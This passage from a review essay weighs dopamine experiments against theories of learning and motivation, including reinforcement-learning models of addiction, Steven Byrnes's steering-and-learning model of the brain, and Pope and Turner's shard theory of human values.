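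The effort a reward requires matters to animals even when the reward is dopamine. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that mice changed how fast they pressed when the number of presses required for each stimulation changed, as if to control how often it came. Unlike pressing for food, their pressing did not decline with satiety.

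Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues let mice stimulate their own dopamine neurons, then paired the stimulation with foot shocks. Bech and colleagues note that only some mice kept stimulating themselves despite the shocks. In their 2018 study, Pascoli and Lüscher's group found that these mice had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum. Strengthening these connections made mice that had stopped start again, and weakening them had the opposite effect.

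These mice had taken no drug, so differences in how their bodies process drugs cannot explain why some persisted and others gave up. Redish's model could explain it if persistent mice learn faster. If a shock subtracts 2 from the value of a choice, the drug in the first table outweighs the shock after 13 doses, and a slower learner needs more doses. The model then predicts that mice that give up would persist if they had more stimulation before the shocks began. The changes in the orbitofrontal connection instead suggest that the mice differ in how their brains weigh a reward against the pain that comes with it.

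### Wanting, habits and hidden states

In Robinson and Berridge's theory of incentive sensitization, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system respond more strongly to drugs and their cues, so craving grows while pleasure stays the same or fades. *The Effects of Electrical and Optical Stimulation of Midbrain Dopaminergic Neurons* describes a similar pattern in four rats that pressed for light stimulation of their dopamine neurons. The rats kept pressing through a two-hour session, but their 50-kilohertz calls, which many researchers take as a sign of pleasure, declined within half an hour and almost disappeared.

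This does not decide between the two theories, because Redish also treats value as closer to wanting than to liking. The theories differ on what makes craving grow. In Redish's model, a cue gains value only through further doses. In incentive sensitization, a change in the brain's state can immediately increase the pull of a known cue, as in the rats that suddenly wanted salt. Incentive sensitization can therefore more easily explain why stress or a small dose can revive an old craving. Redish's model could include sensitization by letting D grow with use, but that growth would then need its own explanation.

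Habit theories start from a different symptom, which is that people keep taking a drug they no longer value. A rat that has become ill after eating a food normally stops pressing the lever for it, but after long training it may keep pressing. Redish cites several studies in which cocaine, amphetamine or alcohol caused this insensitivity to lost value, and a 2010 model by Piray and colleagues in which drugs speed up habit learning in the dorsal striatum. Cocaine may also damage control by goals, the alternative to habit. In *The selective D3Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight*, rats were worse at linking neutral cues four weeks after they stopped taking cocaine. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* makes the same distinction for people, whose drug use could reflect stronger habits, weaker control by goals, or both.

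In 2013, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a hierarchical model in which abstract plans help to teach more detailed actions, and the drug adds a bias at each level. If the drug's true value is 1 and each level adds 0.2, the top level values it at 1.2, the next at 1.4 and the third at 1.6. A user could therefore judge the drug not worth taking and still take it. The value at each level settles, so the model doesn't require it to grow without limit. But habits cannot be the whole explanation. As Redish observes, someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is not repeating a well-practised movement, and craving requires an expectation of what the drug will bring.

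Relapse is as hard to explain with the 2004 model as the return of extinguished responses is with simple TD. In hidden-state models, a user who abstains in a clinic still assigns the drug its old value in the old surroundings. Redish and colleagues also applied their 2007 hidden-state model to gambling. Wins raised the value of a situation, but losses could lead the gambler to decide that the situation was a different one. A gambler who explains away losses like this never learns that playing the machine loses money on average. Namboodiri's retrospective model also predicts relapse, but without hidden states.

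### Compulsion in people

Gambling is a problem for any theory in which only a drug can create an error that learning doesn't cancel. *Disordered gambling* raises this objection to Redish's model and adds that human tests of the double dopamine response have been equivocal. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* proposes a way for the error to last without a drug. In its model, the brain predicts future states using a simplified summary formed while the person was giving in to temptation. If this summary stays fixed, the estimated values never quite match the true ones, and an ordinary reward keeps producing a large positive error.

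Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and some patients develop compulsions after they start taking drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors. In a 2010 survey of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17 percent of those taking such drugs and 7 percent of the others. These drugs act steadily for hours, so they may hide the dips in dopamine after losses, but they do not imitate a burst after each win. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* reports a similar effect in animals. Those given cocaine or amphetamine learned less from negative prediction errors but as much as before from positive ones.

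Suppose a bet pays 1 on 30 percent of trials and nothing otherwise. If a gambler's learning rate is 0.2 for both positive and negative errors, the learned value of the bet settles at 0.30, the true average. If the rate for negative errors falls to 0.05, the value settles at about 0.63, where the average upward update (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.37) roughly equals the average downward update (0.7 × 0.05 × 0.63). The bet would then look profitable even if it cost 0.50. This explanation uses ordinary prediction errors, but incentive sensitization also predicts stronger wanting in these patients, and most patients on the drugs develop no compulsion.

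Brain imaging gives mixed support for sensitization. Researchers inject a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for its receptors, so less tracer binding means more dopamine. In 2006 Nora Volkow and colleagues found that videos of cocaine use raised dopamine in the dorsal striatum of people addicted to cocaine, and more so in those who reported stronger craving. The location fits habit theories. Isabelle Boileau and colleagues reported the same year that after a few doses of amphetamine, healthy men released more dopamine in response to the drug, even a year later, as sensitization predicts. But Volkow's group had found in 1997 that a stimulant released less dopamine in detoxified cocaine users than in other people. Robinson and Berridge can reply that sensitization appears mainly in settings the user associates with the drug, which do not include a scanner.

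*Prelude to Passion* found that the reward circuits of cocaine users responded to drug images that they did not consciously see. This supports the idea that cues trigger learned, automatic reactions, which is consistent with every theory discussed here. The tracer scans measure average dopamine over many minutes, so they cannot show whether a person's dopamine neurons signal an RPE.

### What drugs can show about normal learning

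The timing of drug effects also limits what the animal evidence can show. A natural burst of dopamine lasts about a fifth of a second, but a drug can raise dopamine for minutes. If a TD learner updated once a second, an error lasting ten minutes would strengthen 600 states in a row, along with whatever the animal happened to do after taking the drug. Redish's model avoids this by treating the drug as a single surge at the moment of receipt. When cocaine shows blocking, contrary to the model's prediction, the fault may lie in this simplification. Brief bursts could still teach animals about food as the textbook account describes.

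Drugs also do more than raise dopamine. According to *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)*, the setting affects the appeal of heroin and cocaine in opposite ways, in both rats and people. A theory in which dopamine alone makes drugs rewarding cannot easily explain that. The optical experiments are better evidence because they avoid both problems, and their results count against the claim that value grows without limit.

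The fact that people and animals seek drugs that raise dopamine is also weak evidence for RPE, since they would seek these drugs if dopamine signaled wanting instead. An animal's willingness to work for dopamine also does not show that natural rewards teach it in the same way. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, the stimulation did not change the mice's next choices, even though it was strong enough that mice in a different setting repeatedly poked their noses into a port to get it.

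## Mixed dopamine signals and the steering-and-learning model of the brain

Dopamine follows reward in some parts of the brain and threats or actions in others. This fits poorly with a theory that has a single teaching signal, but Steven Byrnes's model of the brain predicts something like it. In his model, dopamine trains many separate predictors, and only one of them corresponds to the textbook value function. Byrnes thinks engineers may one day build AI that learns the way the brain does, and he wants to know how such a system would come to want some things and not others. He published the model in a series of online posts in 2022 and has revised it several times, most recently in June 2026.

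### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that must learn before it is useful and a part that the genes mostly specify in advance. The first, the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The second, the Steering Subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It produces innate reactions, such as a mouse's flight from a dark shape expanding overhead, and sends the signals that train the Learning Subsystem. Humans and squirrels may learn in much the same way, but humans come to seek status and squirrels to bury nuts because their innate circuits reward different things.

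This division makes it hard to explain how any learned idea can trigger an innate reaction. Genes can wire the mouse's escape reaction to a detector in the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem with a mostly innate layout, but not to the visual cortex. Which cortical neurons come to represent birds depends on what the mouse sees. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of someone who feels ashamed after blundering in front of a scientist they admire, although no innate circuit contains the idea of a scientist.

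Byrnes's solution is the Thought Assessor, a learned predictor of one signal from the Steering Subsystem. One assessor might predict crying, another goosebumps, and another the release of a stress hormone. Each can use any activity in the cortex as a clue. If thoughts of kittens shivering in the rain have often come before tears, the crying assessor learns to respond to such thoughts. The innate circuits therefore receive a list of predictions in a fixed format and can react to a thought without decoding it. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or even thousands of assessors.

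The thoughts come from the Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex. A thought here means whatever the cortex is doing at the moment, including perceiving, remembering and planning. The innate circuits combine the assessors' predictions with information about hunger, pain and so on to produce a signal called valence, which marks the thought as good or bad overall. A thought with positive valence persists and can set off movement, while one with negative valence gives way to another. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while conditions improve and turns in a random direction when they get worse.

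In actor-critic terms, the Thought Generator is the actor combined with a model of the world, and the assessor that predicts valence is the critic. Byrnes assigns most of the striatum to this critic and a few similar ones, so he also disagrees with the textbook division of the striatum into a ventral critic and a dorsal actor.

### The predictor loop

Each assessor contains a short-term predictor, which learns to output now what its training signal will be a fraction of a second later. To make it predict further ahead, the innate circuits sometimes send its own output back as the training signal. Byrnes describes two modes. In override mode, the innate circuits have evidence of their own and set the signal to some value R, whatever the prediction P. In defer-to-predictor mode they have no such evidence and simply copy P. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the errors are:

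Override: error = R(now) − P(0.3 seconds ago)

Defer to predictor: error = P(now) − P(0.3 seconds ago)

The first line is ordinary supervised learning, in which the learner finds out the right answer, and the second is the TD error without reward or discounting. Byrnes therefore calls the circuit a hybrid of the two.

In his main example, he is cold and his sweater is upstairs, half a minute away. Wearing it has a valence of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the thought "I'm getting my sweater" starts with a predicted valence of 0. The first time, someone talks him into going. On the stairs, the innate circuits copy the prediction, which stays at 0, so he learns nothing. When he puts the sweater on, its warmth triggers an override. The error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the prediction attached to the thought rises to 0.5. The next time he is cold, the thought has a valence of 0.5 as soon as it occurs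 to him, which keeps him climbing the stairs even though nothing good has happened yet.

A temporal difference (TD) learner with a separate value for each 0.3 seconds would divide the 30-second climb up the stairs to get the sweater into 100 states. Value would spread back by one state per trip, so the learner would assign no value to the bottom of the stairs until the hundredth trip. In Byrnes's model, one trip is enough because the same thought is active at the bottom of the stairs and when the person puts on the sweater. He estimates that a step-by-step learner would need about ten million holidays before it could plan a holiday a month in advance.

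This answers a real objection to TD learning, but by choosing a convenient state. Critics of hidden-state models complain about the same freedom to choose states. Unless researchers can measure a thought independently, a theorist can always propose one that lasts exactly as long as the explanation requires.

### Value as the next reward

In Byrnes's model, value is roughly the next override, whenever that comes, rather than the textbook's discounted sum of future rewards. His evidence is that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. The table shows the value when the pain starts if each second of pain counts as −1.

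| Rule | 20 seconds of pain | 40 seconds of pain |
|---|---|---|
| Sum without discounting | −20 | −40 |
| Sum with γ = 0.9 per second | −8.8 | −9.9 |
| Next override | −1 | −1 |

The middle row weakens Byrnes's argument, since ordinary discounting already makes the two injuries almost equally bad. He also accepts that either rule can reproduce the other's results if reward depends on value, and he claims only that the brain is closer to his rule. An experiment with two rewards would be more informative. If a cue leads to a drop of juice after one second, its textbook value is 0.9. Adding a second drop two seconds after the first raises this value to 1.63, so under the textbook rule dopamine at the cue should increase. Under Byrnes's rule, the second drop should make little difference.

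Byrnes's simple model also runs into difficulty because it omits discounting. When a thought and its prediction hold steady in defer-to-predictor mode, the model's error is exactly zero. But when Campbell and colleagues held the activity of D1 neurons steady in mice, dopamine settled below its baseline, as it would if it signaled a discounted TD error. Byrnes allows that the brain may discount the future and leaves this out only for simplicity. Adding discounting would fit the result, but it would also make his loop harder to tell apart from TD.

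The two versions imply that fear fades in different ways. Byrnes retells a story by David Burns, who wrote a book on therapy and was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. Burns stood terrified on top of a ladder for about a quarter of an hour, until the fear suddenly vanished for good. On Byrnes's reading, the fear assessor kept predicting fear and the innate circuits kept copying that prediction, until the circuits overrode it and the assessor learned. In a TD learner with a γ of 0.9 per second and a learning rate of 0.1, the fear prediction would instead fall by 1 percent every second, and by half in just over a minute. The story fits the version in which fear vanishes suddenly, but it is one man's recollection. In the 2024 edition of *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes admitted that his interpretation felt like "speculation piled on top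 of speculation", a remark the current edition omits.

### Narrow and broad reinforcement learning

In Byrnes's model, reward depends partly on what the animal is thinking, whereas textbook algorithms usually calculate it only from the state of the world and the action taken. Going to the gym can have positive valence when someone thinks of keeping a New Year's resolution and negative valence when they think of a cold, smelly room. Someone lying alone in bed can think of a joke, laugh and enjoy it, although nothing around them has changed.

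This is one reason Byrnes separates two meanings of reinforcement learning. The narrow sense refers to the algorithms and assumptions in current textbooks, and Byrnes thinks the brain is too strange to fit it. The broad sense covers anything that obeys the law of effect, Edward Thorndike's 1898 proposal that animals repeat actions that turn out well and avoid those that turn out badly. For example, a child who touches a hot stove probably won't do it again, and will also use what they know about the world to stay away from stoves. When Byrnes says the brain does model-based reinforcement learning, he means only this mixture of learning from consequences and planning.

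Because of this distinction, much of the dispute about TD doesn't affect his position. Evidence against a fixed learning rate or a critic in the ventral striatum counts against a narrow claim that he doesn't make. But his broad claim is so modest that hardly any dopamine experiment could refute it. Namboodiri, Berridge and Uchida disagree about much else, but none of them denies that animals learn from consequences. The loops and assessors therefore need separate evidence.

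### Dopamine at unpleasant events

The best evidence for separate assessors comes from brain regions where dopamine rises when something bad happens. If a mouse freezes in terror, the assessor for freezing should have predicted it, so its error signal should be positive even though the event is worse than the mouse expected. Byrnes places the assessors for bodily reactions in parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens.

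In 2020 Jeroen Verharen and colleagues identified five regions where dopamine rises when something unpleasant happens. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021), an early version of his model, Byrnes noted that he expected such training in four of them: the medial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum and two parts of the amygdala. The fifth was the tail of the striatum. *Stimulation of VTA dopamine inputs to LH upregulates orexin neuronal activity* likewise describes dopamine in the medial prefrontal cortex and amygdala as responding mainly to unpleasant events.

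The inputs to dopamine neurons give the model mixed support. *Presynaptic Mu Opioid Receptors Suppress the Functional Connectivity of Ventral Tegmental Area* traces inputs to a group of dopamine neurons associated with aversion and pain. Two of the sources, the lateral hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey, are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes thinks the training signals originate. But the excitatory inputs from these two areas and a third, the lateral habenula, reached largely the same dopamine neurons. The model's dozens of assessors have different targets and so need different signals, while neurons that pool their inputs look more like a general alarm. Smaller specialised groups could still exist within this population.

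According to *Safety out of control*, a 2016 review, neurons that respond to different things cause no confusion if they project to different targets. But if neurons excited by reward are intermingled with neurons excited by punishment, someone has to explain how the receiving cells interpret the mixture. Byrnes's model therefore needs the targets to be separate.

Salience remains a rival explanation. *The Aversion Function of the Limbic Dopaminergic Neurons* reports that some researchers attribute the rise in dopamine to alertness rather than to unpleasantness. Mapping dopamine responses by brain region cannot settle this, because a frightened animal is usually alert and freezing at the same time. Recording dopamine in a small part of the amygdala that controls freezing would be a better test. If dopamine there trains a freezing assessor, it should rise when a shock makes the mouse freeze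 but not when an equally strong shock makes it run. If dopamine signals salience instead, it should rise both times.

Some recordings fit the model badly. Kutlu and colleagues saw dopamine rise at shocks in the core of the accumbens, but Byrnes assigns only the shell to bodily reactions, so dopamine in the core should have fallen. The study of the lateral hypothalamus found dopamine signals there much like those in the accumbens, although the model treats the hypothalamus as innate. In *new version of intro to brain like agi safety* (2026), Byrnes notes that innate circuits also store changing quantities, much as a video game tracks a player's health. That could explain why experience alters the hypothalamus, but not why it receives what looks like a reward prediction error.

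### A withdrawn argument and the tail of the striatum

Byrnes once counted the mixed signals in Engelhard's dopamine neurons as evidence for separate training signals. He withdrew the argument in 2024, after Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that there was a different explanation. In Lee and Daw's model, the neurons' partial errors have to mix before they reach the synapses, whereas training signals for different assessors must stay separate. Variety among the neurons therefore doesn't show that the brain has separate training signals. Byrnes now says that Lee and Daw's model is closer to his own view of the valence circuit than anything else in the literature, though it doesn't fully match.

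Byrnes has a separate explanation for the tail of the striatum. In the 2021 post he suggested that the tail helps to choose what to look at. Suppose an animal spots a lion hidden in the grass. The lion is bad news for the animal's plans, so the main valence system gets a dip in dopamine. But looking there was the right choice, so the tail gets a burst. The tail would then be a small reinforcement learning system with its own reward, like the one he suspects trains muscles to move smoothly and efficiently. He later said that most of the post's anatomy is wrong, but he still stands by its general reasons for having several reward signals and still treats the tail as a special case.

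Attention explains some of the Harvard group's results well. New objects and loud noises deserve attention, and mice without tail dopamine failed to avoid air puffs but still avoided a bitter taste, which they did not need to watch for. The London group's results are harder to explain this way. Byrnes expected a burst for finding anything dangerous or exciting, yet tail dopamine barely responded to water, even in thirsty mice. It rose during practised turns, when there was nothing to find, and the size of the rise depended on how predictable the turn was. Calling every turn a shift of attention would only redescribe this result. Action prediction error (APE) predicted it, so APE explains the sound task better, and attention is a serious alternative only for the threat experiments.

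In Byrnes's model, an APE learner would be a short-term predictor trained to predict the action the animal has just taken. In 2021 Byrnes expected this kind of learning for involuntary reactions such as flinching but not for voluntary movement, though he was unsure where the line fell. He could easily extend it to voluntary movement, but the training signal would then come from the animal's own past choices instead of an innate circuit, and a habit could grow stronger after its rewards had stopped. Byrnes regards it as almost a tautology that people do something exactly when the thought of doing it has positive valence, but a habit trained by APE could be an exception.

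### Neutral sounds, looking back and the salt lever

In the 2021 post, the cortex learns facts about the world without dopamine, by predicting what it will sense next. That conflicts with Sharpe's silencing experiment, in which rats failed to link neutral sounds, and with the dopamine errors that Costa recorded for such sounds. Byrnes could reply that an unexpected sound triggers an innate reaction, such as turning towards it, and that dopamine helps the brain predict the reaction. That might explain the recordings, but not the rats' failure to learn. To explain both, he would have to let dopamine train knowledge as well as valence, though innate circuits could still determine what the animal wants.

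Retrospective learning would require a bigger change to the predictor loop. The loop adjusts connections that were active just before the training signal arrived, so it cannot explain how rewards weakened the memory of a tone that Jeong's mice had not heard for days. It also cannot explain why mice would learn in a tenth as many trials when rewards are ten times rarer. Byrnes recently added that the brain sometimes suspends learning, for example when a phone alarm interrupts someone working on an equation, because the alarm is not evidence about the algebra. This addition lets the learning rate drop to zero but does not make it rise with the time between rewards.

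A brain that learned by looking back from rewards to their causes, as in Namboodiri's model, would still need innate circuits. The Steering Subsystem could determine which events are meaningful from the start. Namboodiri's learning rule would then replace Byrnes's loop but leave the two subsystems in place.

Separate assessors help most in explaining the salt experiment. When the lever appears, the valence assessor predicts something bad, while another assessor predicts the taste of salt. Innate circuits that detect the lack of sodium combine the salt prediction with the body's need and override the valence prediction, so the rat wants the lever before it has tasted anything. A salt assessor would also provide the link between cue and appetite that Zhang and Berridge's model lacked. If researchers can find the salt assessor, they could test the idea by silencing it, which should leave rats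 short of sodium still avoiding the lever. The model must also explain why, in earlier experiments, rats newly short of sodium did not choose actions that had once produced salt. If the thought of such an action also brings a prediction of salt, the same override should make the rats choose it.

### Cell types and objections to the division

The division into two subsystems has some support from outside dopamine research. The essay in Asterisk argues that a general learner can use many copies of a few cell types, whereas innate circuits for many different purposes need many specialized parts. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, found very high diversity of cell types in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. The pattern may be similar in humans. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain*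 describes an unusually varied class of neurons that is most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain, and least common in the telencephalon, which includes the cortex and striatum.

Another mouse atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, complicates the argument. It sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters by which genes were active. The lower parts of the brain had more types of neuron than the upper parts, but those types resembled one another more closely. The size of this gap therefore depends on how finely researchers divide similar cells. A low count also doesn't prove that the cortex learns from scratch, since a few kinds of cell could still inherit useful connections.

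Specialised dopamine signals are clearer in other animals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which supplies its own compartments in the mushroom body, a learning centre. In songbirds, fewer than 15 percent of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area project to the circuits for singing, and these are the ones that signal errors in the song. They compare each note with the bird's memory of its tutor's song, and the error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. This reward is calculated partly from something the bird has learned, as Byrnes's model requires. The essay's author, who had proposed a similar idea in 2016, still thinks the theory's details are far from validated.

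Many researchers reject the division between learning and steering systems. Byrnes names Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby among those who think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of an AI model and think the cortex has useful abilities from the start. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, by contrast, explicitly supports the view that the cortex learns from scratch. The disagreement is partly a matter of degree, because Byrnes accepts that genes determine the cortex's large-scale wiring and the settings of its learning rules. If that wiring reliably made one patch of cortex represent faces, innate circuits could connect to the patch directly, and the brain would have less need for assessors.

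### What the model predicts and what it can absorb

Byrnes's model is too flexible for much of the dopamine evidence to test. He is open to dopamine carrying the training signal, the error or the negative of either, so both a rise and a dip could fit. The two modes can blend, and the rule for value can lie somewhere between his and the textbook's. If a region's dopamine matches no assessor, he can treat the region as another small reinforcement learning system with its own reward, as he did with the tail of the striatum.

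Researchers could remove some of this freedom by following one signal through learning, because Byrnes would then have to choose between calling it a training signal and calling it an error. Suppose a mouse always freezes fully, which counts as 1, and the freezing assessor's prediction climbs from 0 to 1 over many trials. A training signal would stay at 1 throughout, while an error would shrink from 1 to 0.

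Other parts of the model already make predictions that could fail.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Each bodily reaction has its own training signal | The same dopamine neurons train freezing, flight and the release of stress hormones |
| Innate circuits supply that signal | Dopamine still teaches the reaction normally after researchers silence the innate circuit for it |
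| Assessors handle learned triggers, and innate circuits handle innate ones | Destroying the freezing assessor stops a mouse from freezing at a looming shadow as well as at a learned cue |
| Learning facts about the world does not need dopamine | Rats cannot link neutral sounds while their dopamine neurons are silent |

Sharpe and colleagues have already reported the result in the last row. To get the other three results, researchers would have to find an individual assessor, and Byrnes says he has no very solid evidence either way on whether the amygdala contains them. The division into two subsystems could still be right even if all four claims were wrong. Innate circuits could train the cortex and striatum through neurons that release other chemicals, while dopamine only set the learning rate.

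## Shard theory after the dopamine evidence

Shard theory and Byrnes's model both divide the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a small innate part that rewards it, but the innate part does less in shard theory. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published the theory online in September 2022. They wanted to explain how people come to care about things such as friendship, and they doubted that genes could specify these things directly.

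### How a shard forms

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. The first is that connections in the cortex start out largely random at the local level, so genes do not specify most of its circuits. The second is that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense and think next and correcting its mistakes, which is called self-supervised learning. The third is that the brain also does reinforcement learning. When innate circuits in the brainstem and midbrain respond to an event such as sugar on the tongue, the thoughts that led to it become more likely to recur in similar situations.

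Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. When the baby drinks, the sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before, such as reaching for a pouch in view. With more rewards, the baby also learns to move around to find a pouch and to work out where one might be. Together these learned influences make up a juice shard. When the shard is active, the baby is more likely to choose plans that lead to juice. Pope and Turner describe active shards as bidding for different plans, but they don't mean that shards are miniature people in the baby's head.

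Adult values are supposed to grow in the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile triggering a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. *Shard Theory*, David Udell's 2022 overview, adds that shards can protect themselves. Someone who dislikes their own selfish streak might turn down a prestigious law school because success there would reward and strengthen that streak.

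Turner also argued that "reward is not the optimization target." Reward changes which thoughts recur, but the person isn't necessarily pursuing reward. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends was probably thinking about the friends and the pizza, so the reward strengthens those thoughts. They would come to pursue reward for its own sake only if thoughts about reward had led them to the pizza.

### Turner's test

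When a reader asked how to falsify shard theory, Turner answered that the best way was to attack its assumptions about the brain. "If the brain didn't do RL [reinforcement learning]," Turner wrote, "that would seem sufficient to discount the reasoning." Turner added that shards would probably explain little about human values if evolution had built most of the mind from specialised modules.

No dopamine experiment comes close to showing that the brain lacks reinforcement learning. In Namboodiri's account, animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. In Coddington's, they learn from how well an action worked. Greenstreet's mice need a reward system to discover which turn is correct before repetition can make it a habit. Berridge and Robinson deny that dopamine teaches animals what rewards are worth, but they agree that animals learn what rewards are worth.

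However, this is weak support for shard theory. Pope and Turner assume only that the brain somehow reinforces successful thoughts, which is reinforcement learning in Byrnes's broad sense. The theory's more specific claims are easier to test.

### Values tied to contexts

Shard theory predicts that a value will influence someone mainly in situations like those in which it formed. Much of the animal evidence fits this prediction. Extinguished responses return when an animal goes back to the old context, and a mouse can learn to turn left at one sound without developing a general preference for the left.

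*Shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 essay that compares the theory with textbook psychology, describes similar evidence from people. Brian Anderson and colleagues asked volunteers to find circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The volunteers became quicker at finding the colours that had earned money, and the effect was larger in those who released more dopamine. The experiment shows that past reward can change what draws a person's attention, though this is not the same as coming to value a colour.

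Greenstreet's action prediction errors help explain how context-bound influences form, but they strengthen an action because the animal repeats it, whether or not it brings a reward. If a habit formed this way counts as a shard, reward is not the only thing that strengthens shards. Otherwise, shard theory leaves out an influence on decisions that can outlast the reward that started it.

The same finding affects Udell's account of accidental habits. In that account, reward also strengthens random twitches that come before it, but the twitches stay weak because they are as likely to come before something bad. If repetition alone strengthens actions, a twitch that recurs often enough in one situation could become entrenched anyway.

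The 2024 essay's main criticism is that people are less tied to context than the theory suggests. Someone on a diet can notice themselves reaching for juice and choose water instead, because a conscious goal connects situations that conditioning would keep separate. Pope and Turner can reply that the goal is itself a shard that can plan, so a health shard might steer someone away from the sweet shop before the sweets can tempt them. The essay answers that nobody would need a diet if such shards reliably outweighed competing ones.

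It also points out that people get many of their long-term goals from what others say or do, and that conditioning can make someone reach for a thing without having any concept of it. A shard theorist could treat the approval of others as a reward. But a child may copy a goal before being rewarded for pursuing it, so the theory would still need to explain why imitation works.

### What dopamine strengthens

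In shard theory, reward shapes what a person wants, while self-supervised learning builds their knowledge of the world. The experiments with neutral sounds make this division less clear. Dopamine rose when a sound surprised Costa's rats, although no sound had yet led to food. When Sharpe's group triggered dopamine between sounds, the rats learned which sound followed which, but the stimulation did not give the sounds any value of their own.

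A burst of dopamine is therefore not always a reinforcement event in the sense that Pope and Turner need. It can cause an animal to learn a fact without making the animal want anything. Shard theory could still be true, because it does not require every burst to have the same effect. But even with a perfect record of a person's dopamine, a researcher could no longer predict that person's values without also knowing what the person had learned from each burst.

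Udell's version goes further and holds that the innate reward circuits detect only simple things, such as sugar, and cannot use what the cortex has learned about the world. Udell acknowledges that this makes it puzzling that older people are often better at recognising which of their past actions was a mistake, sometimes long afterwards. Their greater understanding should not help if the circuits that assign credit have no access to it.

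The dopamine evidence suggests that what the cortex has learned affects the teaching signal. In Starkweather's mice, silencing part of the prefrontal cortex changed how dopamine prediction errors depended on the wait for a reward. In Costa's rats, inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex reduced the dopamine response to a sound whose connection with food the rats had to infer. This influence makes it less surprising that credit assignment improves with experience, but it requires giving up the idea that the signal depends only on simple sensations. Pope and Turner had allowed for such a change, since they expected people to start with a crude method of credit assignment and develop better ones.

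### Crude credit and looking back

Udell suggests that the brain might use a crude method in which a reward strengthens everything the brain has computed in the past 30 seconds, except what it was already computing just before then. The exception keeps a constant background noise from getting credit, much as Namboodiri's model subtracts how often a cue would have been present by chance.

The two methods give different results when rewards arrive without the learner's action. Suppose a baby has had ten drinks of juice. It reached for a pouch before nine of them and heard a parent's voice before nine of them. At other times, it reaches for a pouch 10 percent of the time and hears the voice 90 percent of the time. A parent then gives the baby ten more drinks without the baby reaching for any, and the voice again comes before nine.

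| | Reaching for the pouch | Parent's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Udell's method, after 10 drinks | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Udell's method, after 20 drinks | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Looking back, after 10 drinks | 0.80 | 0 |
| Looking back, after 20 drinks | 0.35 | 0 |

In the top two rows, each drink adds 1 to whatever was active before it but not earlier, so reaching gets about 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. The bottom two rows show the share of drinks that each event preceded, minus how often the event occurs anyway. After ten drinks, both methods give most of the credit to reaching. The extra drinks don't change the reaching shard under Udell's method, but they more than halve its association under the retrospective method.

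In Jeong's extinction experiments, rewards that came without a tone weakened the mice's memory of the tone. If human values work the same way, a person could lose an old value without acting on it and being disappointed, because the same reward now came from elsewhere. That would be a substantial change to shard theory, in which an inactive shard should mostly stay as it was. But Jeong's mice learned about tones, and nobody has shown that the brain treats thoughts and plans the same way.

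The spacing of rewards also matters. Burke's mice needed about a tenth as many rewards to learn when the rewards came ten times less often. If each reward added a fixed amount to a shard, spacing would make no difference. But Pope and Turner never specified a learning rule, so shard theory can allow the amount to vary. The strength of a value would then depend on how many rewards had reinforced it and how rare they were.

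### Wanting salt for the first time

The rats that suddenly wanted salt are harder for shard theory to explain. Any shard connected with the salt lever should have made them avoid it, yet they approached it before any new reinforcement.

A reader put this experiment to Pope and Turner, along with an example about motherhood. Before their first pregnancy, females of many mammal species avoid the young of their own species and may kill them. The hormones of pregnancy change the brain, and after giving birth, the mother grooms and cares for her young, which she has never done before. One of the two researchers conceded that innate mechanisms predict both findings better than a version of shard theory that contains only reinforcement and self-supervised learning.

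The motherhood example is less damaging to shard theory than the salt experiment. Hormones might make contact with the young rewarding, and the mother could then learn the rest quickly. The rats in the salt experiment had no reward to learn from. To explain their behavior, shard theory needs something like Byrnes's innate circuits, which can combine a learned prediction of a taste with the body's present need.

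Adding such circuits would limit shard theory more than refute it. They make sense for appetites that track a bodily need, such as hunger and thirst, because evolution could link a shortage to a taste. An innate circuit that could make someone suddenly value honesty is much harder to identify. Shard theory might still be roughly right about values like honesty, which Pope and Turner most wanted to explain, but the dopamine experiments hardly test whether it is.

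### Genes and the blank slate

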